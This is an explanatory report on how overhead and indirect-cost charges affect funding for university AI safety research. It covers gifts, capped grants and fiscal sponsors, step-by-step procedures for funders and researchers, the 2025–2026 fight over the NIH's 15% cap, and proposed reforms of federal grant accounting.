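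A researcher who needs a new sponsor can look for one while the funder is still deciding. Convergence Analysis promises an answer within two weeks of an introductory call. Delays after payment may matter more, because a university can take months to hire someone whom a nonprofit could engage as a contractor in days. Saving time and effort was the most common benefit in BERI's survey of its users.

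Starting work early can be a mistake on any of these routes. Under Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, a grantee cannot charge the grant for expenses incurred before its effective date, which is normally the day the last party signs. A group that has to hire a contractor sooner should ask for an earlier effective date while the grant is being processed.

A gift formally gives the researcher the most freedom, but how much more than a grant depends on the funder. Coefficient Giving doesn't require formal written reports by default and typically checks progress about every six months. If the award has an end date, the group must return any money it hasn't spent or formally committed by then, unless it gets an extension. A signed contract counts as a commitment, so a professor could keep money for a postdoc by signing the postdoc's contract before the award ends.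 If the award has no end date, the group can keep spending until the money runs out. On terms like these, a capped grant may be nearly as flexible as a gift.

For the donor, the order is roughly reversed, and paying a sponsor does not restore the control that a gift gives up.

It is hard to arrange in advance for funding to follow a researcher to a new job. If the professor leaves Berkeley with half of the $984,500 gift unspent, the university will probably keep the $492,250 for similar research. Even if Berkeley transferred the money to Stanford, another $36,463 would go to Stanford's 8% charge. If a grant requires the return of unspent money, the funder could take back the balance and make a new award to the professor's next university, but it would not have to. A project inside a sponsor can continue when its leader changes jobs, but whether it can leave with its money depends on the sponsorship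 agreement.

The sponsor's low fee also covers less than a university's overhead does, because Berkeley still has to provide students, academic appointments and campus rooms. The figure for a sponsor that spends the money itself is mostly theoretical for the budget heavy in tuition and servers, since a quarter of a million dollars would go to the university as tuition anyway.

A lower charge does not remove the cost of the shared services. On the first budget, Berkeley's negotiated rate would produce $605,000 of overhead on $1,000,000 of research. A capped grant pays $100,000, leaving $505,000 unrecovered. On the budget heavy in tuition and servers, the unrecovered amount is only $51,250, but that excludes the cost of powering the servers. If a sponsor spends the money on work done on campus, Berkeley receives nothing, even for services it may still provide, such as the research security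 support listed in the University of California's *3 Things To Know About Facilities & Administrative Costs*.

### A procedure for funders

1. Decide whether the work needs students, university employees or campus space. If it needs none of them, pay a nonprofit to do it. If a University of California professor will direct the work, the award should normally go through the campus.
2. If the work belongs at a university that accepts the funder's cap, make a capped grant. Consider a gift instead where the gift charge is lower than the cap. At Stanford, the 8% charge would leave $1,018,519 of the $1.1 million.
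3. If the university won't accept a cap, make a gift. A funder that needs milestones or the return of unspent money can't do this, so it should either publish a cap for all universities and ask again, or pay the full rate. The full rate may be acceptable if most of the budget is tuition and equipment.
4. Pay the university directly, without a sponsor in between. The exceptions are a larger project that a charity leads, and a foreign university that the donor can support only through a US charity.

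### A procedure for researchers

1. Get the funder's overhead limit, its base and a draft award letter, and ask the research office whether the money is a gift or a sponsored award. If the answer is a gift, budget for the gift fee and skip the next step.
2. Ask who will cover the overhead that the funder won't pay. With a 10% cap and $1,000,000 of direct costs, all eligible, MIT would need to find $520,000. Harvard's arts and sciences faculty, with its 15% minimum, would need $50,000. If nobody will cover the gap, change the budget or the route before applying.
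3. Ask a nonprofit to handle only the purchases or contractors that the university would delay. If they are part of a project for which the university already has an award, get the research office's agreement first.
4. For an award of around $60,000, use whichever route is already set up, unless it charges the full rate.
5. Before accepting a gift, find out whether unspent money could follow a move to another university. A researcher who expects to leave soon, and whose university would keep the money, should ask for a smaller gift now or for a grant that the funder is willing to transfer.

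## Who pays the overhead that philanthropy does not

When Coefficient Giving pays $40,000 of overhead on the Berkeley theory group's $400,000 budget, it leaves $153,600 of the campus's usual charge unpaid. Universities say the unpaid amount is a real cost, and that tuition, state funding and other income subsidise capped grants. The case for low caps is that donors gave the money for research, and that a small group using whiteboards and rented computing adds very little to the cost of running a campus.

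Universities and defenders of caps are partly measuring different things. Universities count the group's share of all overhead, while defenders count what the university would save if the group weren't there.

### The size of the shortfall

US universities reported $7.07 billion of unrecovered overhead in the 2024 financial year, or 6% of the $117.7 billion they spent on research. These figures are from *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds, R&D field*, a table from the annual survey run by NCSES, the National Science Foundation's statistics agency. The shortfall was $6.8 billion a year earlier, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). Universities have begun to announce their 2025 survey results (VCU News, *VCU climbs to No. 42 among public universities*, 2 December 2026), so the 2024 total will soon be out of date.

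Foundations and other nonprofits probably account for less than half of the shortfall. They paid for $6.7 billion of university research in 2024. Assume that full overhead was 42% of direct costs, the average that the NIH pays. If they all paid 10%, they would have left about $1.9 billion unpaid, or $2.8 billion if they had paid no overhead. On this rough estimate, most of the $7.07 billion shortfall comes from other sponsors, including federal programmes that limit overhead.

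AI safety grants account for a far smaller part of the national shortfall. Nonprofits paid for only $110 million of research in computer and information sciences, compared with $2.6 billion from the federal government, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. Even if none of that $110 million included overhead, the unpaid overhead at Berkeley's full rate would be about $66 million, or less than 1% of the national shortfall. Some safety research happens in philosophy or law departments, but capped safety grants are still too small to threaten university finances as a whole. The effect on a single department can be much larger. In the MIT example, the department would have to arrange $158,400 for one grant.

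The national total is an estimate of average costs. For NCSES's *Higher Education Research and Development Survey*, universities calculate the shortfall on externally funded research by applying an overhead rate and subtracting what they received. A theory project therefore counts as if it used as much overhead per eligible dollar as a chemistry project. NCSES describes the reporting of this item as a known source of error. AAU points out that the total also leaves out administrative costs above the federal 26% cap, which lowers it.

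State law helps decide which money covers the overhead that grants leave unpaid. California lets its universities use state appropriations for unreimbursed federal overhead, while South Dakota forbids its universities to use state money or tuition for overhead. According to *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* (2025), from the National Education Association, a teachers' union, restrictions like South Dakota's are more common. A public university in such a state has to use other income, so the familiar complaint that tuition pays for capped grants will not be true everywhere.

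### Average cost and marginal cost

The theory group's unpaid $153,600 is a share of average costs. Marginal cost, the extra spending that one more group causes, can be much lower. Suppose the group's budget lasts a year and the university has to rent four desks for it, at the total of $28,800 a year assumed earlier. Coefficient Giving's $40,000 would cover the rent and leave $11,200 towards payroll, purchasing and grant accounts. If the university already had empty offices, the $40,000 might exceed its extra spending on the group.

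Paying only marginal cost works for one group, but forty such groups need 160 desks, which could mean a new building. The university would also have to hire people to handle their contracts and visas. Any funder can describe its own grant as the extra one, and if they all paid only marginal cost, nobody would pay for the building.

The argument for low caps also applies mainly to building costs. A theory group hires people, books flights and files accounts much as a chemistry group does. Administration can account for up to 26 percentage points of Berkeley's overhead rate, and 26% of the theory group's $320,000 in eligible costs is $83,200, more than twice what the cap pays. So even if the group used no space, the capped overhead would not cover its average share of administration.

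Private funders have a partial answer, because some of that administration exists to satisfy federal rules. The IBM Center for The Business of Government counts 110 new requirements that the government imposed on research grant recipients between 1991 and 2018. A foundation could fairly decline to pay for compliance with those that do not apply to its grants.

Cloud computing adds almost nothing to a campus's utility bill, but servers on campus raise it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the experimental group's $100,000 of servers draw four kilowatts around the clock and electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. They would use about $7,000 of electricity a year, before cooling. A grant with overhead capped at 10% of all direct costs would pay $10,000 of overhead on the servers, enough to cover that electricity for about 17 months. The negotiated rate would add nothing for them, so the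 capped grant pays more overhead on servers.

Capped grants can also cost the university money by lowering its negotiated rate. The rate is calculated by dividing overhead by all research spending, including privately funded research, so a group that is cheap to house lowers it for everyone. The invented university from earlier has $200 million of eligible direct costs and $69 million of facilities costs. If it adds $10 million of capped theory grants that create no new overhead, the facilities part of its rate falls from 34.5% to 32.9% at the next negotiation, while the administrative part stays at its 26% ceiling.

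If federal agencies pay for $120 million of that university's eligible costs, they will pay about $2 million a year less in overhead, while the theory grants bring in only $1 million. The example is extreme, because the new groups would probably take some rooms from teaching and so add to research costs. But it shows that a university can lose money on research that costs it nothing extra, while the federal government benefits. It also means that universities cannot simply pass a foundation's unpaid overhead on to the NIH through a higher rate.

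A funder of theoretical research therefore has a good case for paying less than 60.5% in overhead. It also has a good case for paying only 10% on an occasional grant, but a much weaker one if it plans to support a large part of a department for years.

### What the NIH pays in practice

Comparing 10% with 60.5% also overstates what federal agencies pay. *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025) compares negotiated rates with actual NIH payments at more than 350 institutions. Negotiated rates averaged 58%, but the effective rate (total overhead paid divided by total direct costs paid) averaged 42%.

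Coefficient Giving also applies its 10% limit to total direct costs, so 42% is the better comparison. The foundation therefore pays overhead at about a quarter of the NIH's rate, rather than the sixth calculated from negotiated rates. The NIH average still understates the overhead a federal grant would pay on alignment theory, because little of the budget falls outside the base on which overhead is charged.

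Much of the 16-point gap between the two averages comes from how the rates are calculated, as the three economists explain in *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, a policy brief published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. When the rules remove equipment or subgrants from the base, the same overhead costs are divided by a smaller number and the negotiated rate goes up. This may be why negotiated rates have climbed for decades while effective rates have stayed near 40%. But part of the gap is a real loss to universities, because the NIH restricts overhead on some types of grant.

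The study also can't show whether 42% is the right amount, because it measures what the NIH paid. A university could recover 42% while spending more than it needs to or losing money on every project.

Project-level records are better evidence than published caps of whether private funders pay less. *The distribution of indirect cost recovery in academic research* (Graddy-Reed, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) used such records for sponsored research and found that funders outside the federal government pay lower overhead. Recovery also varied between academic fields within a university, so some departments depend more than others on money from elsewhere to cover their overhead.

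### How foundation caps became an argument for a federal cap

On 7 February 2025 the NIH announced that it would pay overhead at 15% on new and existing grants, in place of negotiated rates. NIH (2025) justified the figure by saying that private foundations pay much less overhead than the government and that universities "readily accept" their grants. Its examples ranged from 10% at the Gates Foundation, for universities, to 15% at the Packard and Templeton foundations. It listed none of the AI safety funders discussed earlier, though their caps are similarly low.

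The notice also cited an analysis of 72 universities, of which 67 would accept grants with no overhead. Harvard required 15% and Caltech 20%. MIT, the University of Michigan and the University of Alabama at Birmingham accepted no overhead rate below their federal rates.

The NIH drew a stronger conclusion from these figures than they support. MIT accepts capped grants only when it can find other money to cover the rest of the overhead. The 67 universities that accept grants with no overhead must also cover it from other funds. The University of California, which accepts many capped grants, estimated in 2012 that its waivers cost up to $356 million a year.

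Universities reply that foundations define direct costs differently. A foundation may pay for rent or an administrator's time as direct costs, while a federal grant would normally treat them as overhead. Foundations also often apply their percentage to a wider base, so Coefficient Giving's 10% comes to 18.2% of Berkeley's federal base for the experimental group. The objection to the NIH's comparison is fair, but a gap of more than 40 percentage points remains.

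Their stronger reply is that a university that can absorb low overhead on its foundation grants could not do the same for its federal ones, because federal funding is so much larger. The federal government paid for $64.7 billion of university research in 2024, nearly ten times as much as nonprofits did. In a post quoted by CROWE (2025), an economics research centre at the University of Wisconsin, the NIH said it expected its cap to save more than $4 billion a year. IFP puts the possible loss to biomedical research at more than $6 billion, nearly as much as nonprofits spend on all university research.

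This reply is an effective argument against the federal cap, but making it means conceding that foundations pay less than their share of average costs. Universities can afford to accept foundations' low rates because few funders pay so little.

### The courts, Congress and the 2026 proposal

States, medical associations and university groups sued as soon as the cap took effect. AAU's *Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) argued that Congress had already forbidden such a change through a rider, a condition it attaches to the NIH's funding. A federal court in Massachusetts permanently blocked the cap in April 2025. Other judges on the same court blocked similar caps at the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Energy and Defense.

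The First Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the Massachusetts judgment on 5 January 2026. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that represented some of the plaintiffs, explains that the court found that the NIH had violated both the rider and the government's own grant regulations. The regulations let an agency depart from negotiated rates for one award or a class of awards, but the NIH had done so for every award. It had also announced and imposed the change in a single step. The court gave weight to Congress's rejection of a general cap proposed in 2017.

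Neither ground depends on whether foundations are a fair benchmark. Congress could therefore still accept the NIH's comparison and change the law.

The administration did not take the case to the Supreme Court within the 90 days it had, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations. The administration gave no public reason and dropped its appeals in the other three cases, but it put the 15% cap in its budget request for 2027. Congress kept the negotiated system in several of its funding laws for 2026, while a statement accompanying the health spending bill directed agencies to discuss alternatives with the appropriations committees.

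OMB's May 2026 proposal to rewrite the federal grant rules would leave negotiated rates alone but require agencies to prefer institutions with lower rates, "all else being equal". Zhang (2026) reports in *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* that political appointees would make these decisions. Universities would also need an agency's prior approval to charge for journal subscriptions, memberships and publication, some of which they now recover as overhead.

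It is hard to predict how much the preference would matter, since two proposals are rarely otherwise equal. Older evidence suggests that it would hurt smaller institutions more. Ehrenberg and Mykula (1999), in *Do Indirect Costs Rates Matter?*, found no sign that high rates made it harder for researchers at major universities to win outside money. Among universities that started with little federal funding, higher rates were associated with less of that funding. But no rule at the time required agencies to favour low rates, so the finding about major universities offers Berkeley only limited reassurance.

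As of early December 2026, the rule is not final. OMB had aimed to finish it by 1 October (Congressional Research Service, *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*, 2026), but Congress froze the rewrite until 11 December. OMB also has at least 164,000 comments to review. In its comments, AAU (2026) gives priority to political influence over awards and the sudden termination of grants. These could cost a university more than a preference for lower rates.

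Other agencies have not waited for OMB's final rule. Knott (2026), in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, describes a letter in which more than 100 organisations complain that the National Science Foundation and the Education Department have proposed rules that match OMB's. The organisations add that NASA and three other departments have tried to bring parts of OMB's text into their own grant policies. Knott expects a legal challenge to the final rule.

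### The universities' alternative

University and research associations have proposed replacing the single overhead percentage with a more detailed budget, called the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. It sorts spending into three categories. Broadly, research performance costs are the project's own costs, essential research performance support is the facilities and compliance work that support the project, and general research operations are the remaining general administration.

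FABBS reports that supporters want Congress to adopt the model across the government and keep the present system running during a two-year transition. At least one university, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, has asked staff to plan for a start in the 2028 financial year, according to the charge letter in its *AY2025-26 Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) Budget Transition Working Group*, though Congress has not approved one.

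In its May proposal, OMB warned that FAIR could raise overhead payments to large organisations and leave the system just as complex. IFP argues that making all overhead a direct cost would be difficult because nobody can say how much of a university's internet service or library belongs to one grant. Researchers and administrators would have to estimate these shares in every proposal. FAIR avoids some of this by keeping a category for general operations, but a university would still need a defensible way to charge each project for space and support.

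If universities itemised costs and charged for the space and services each group used, a funder of alignment theory could see whether theory really is cheap to house. IFP also discusses setting common rates for similar institutions, perhaps according to whether they mostly do laboratory, computational or clinical research. Common rates would help a theory group less, because it would still share a rate with the laboratories on its campus.

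Itemising could also weaken existing caps without anyone changing them, because many costs that Coefficient Giving's 10% limit now covers would be assigned to projects under FAIR. This would have the same effect as a university charging shared costs directly. If Berkeley itemised $60,000 of space, computing support and compliance work for the theory group and the award stayed at $440,000, the group would have $340,000 for research instead of $400,000.

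A funder could prevent this by listing the items it counts as overhead, or it could decide that some itemised costs are worth paying. Secure storage for an unreleased model's weights, for example, may be as necessary to a safety project as a postdoc.

### Evidence from the 1996 accounting rules

Better accounting may control costs without a cap. The Office of Management and Budget's *Cost Principles for Educational Institutions* (1996) added four Cost Accounting Standards to the government's rules for universities. The rules required the consistent classification described earlier and limited which expenses the government would reimburse.

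Anthony Le of the University of Chicago and his coauthors found that the cost of research fell after universities adopted the standards, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How to Make Federal Grant Money Go Further* (2026). Universities also allocated costs more consistently across projects, and there was no observable change in the number of publications or patents the projects produced. The researchers attribute most of the saving to screening, because clearer budgets helped the NIH turn down applicants who were likely to spend money on things other than research. Closer oversight of spending after the award seems to have mattered less.

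The result is encouraging, but *How to Make Federal Grant Money Go Further* does not give the size of the saving, which a funder would need to compare accounting rules with a cap. Any study of the period also has to separate the effects of the standards from those of other changes, such as the doubling of the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003. Publications and patents also would not capture all the harm that tighter rules might do, such as the hours researchers lose to paperwork.

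Some of the cost may also have moved to the universities. A university already at the 26% cap on administration would have had to pay for extra accountants itself, and that spending would not appear in the cost of its grants. *New Business Models for Research Appendix*, from COGR, an association of research universities, called the standards redundant and costly.

*Financial Disclosure by Contractors and Government Funding Allocation* (Chi, 2026) studied a different accounting reform and also found that information changes who gets money. Federal grants to public research universities fell relative to private ones after public universities had to publish fuller accounts, but research output still improved. Federal grants also began to follow earlier private funding more closely, so a foundation's choice of whom to support may affect where federal money later goes.

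Safety funders could adopt the screening idea by asking every applicant for the same short breakdown of administrative and facilities costs. Unlike a flat cap, this would require staff who can judge the answers, which the NIH has but a small foundation may not.

### If federal overhead payments fell

If Congress imposed a 15% rate on the present federal base, safety grants would no longer look like a poor source of overhead. A federal grant with the theory group's budget would bring Berkeley $48,000 of overhead instead of $193,600, only $8,000 more than Coefficient Giving pays. For the experimental group, a federal grant would bring $33,000, compared with $40,000 from the capped grant.

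A university that had lost federal projects might welcome capped grants more at first, because it would have empty offices and staff to keep busy, so the marginal cost of a theory group would be low. But it would also have less money to put towards unpaid overhead. MIT's central allocation for this might shrink, and more departments might refuse to sign such grants. Over several years, universities would probably demand higher minimum rates, raise gift fees and move more office costs into project budgets.

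Some private funders would instead deepen the shortfall, because a foundation that now pays the full negotiated rate would have an obvious reason to ask to pay only 15% as well.

Safety funders could afford to pay more overhead, but the money would come out of research. If Coefficient Giving raised its limit from 10% to 20% and kept the theory group's award at $440,000, the group would have $366,667 for research, or 8% less. The university would receive $73,333 for overhead instead of $40,000. Coefficient Giving could not easily limit that offer to universities in trouble, because Stanford reserves the right to charge a funder any higher rate the funder has paid elsewhere.
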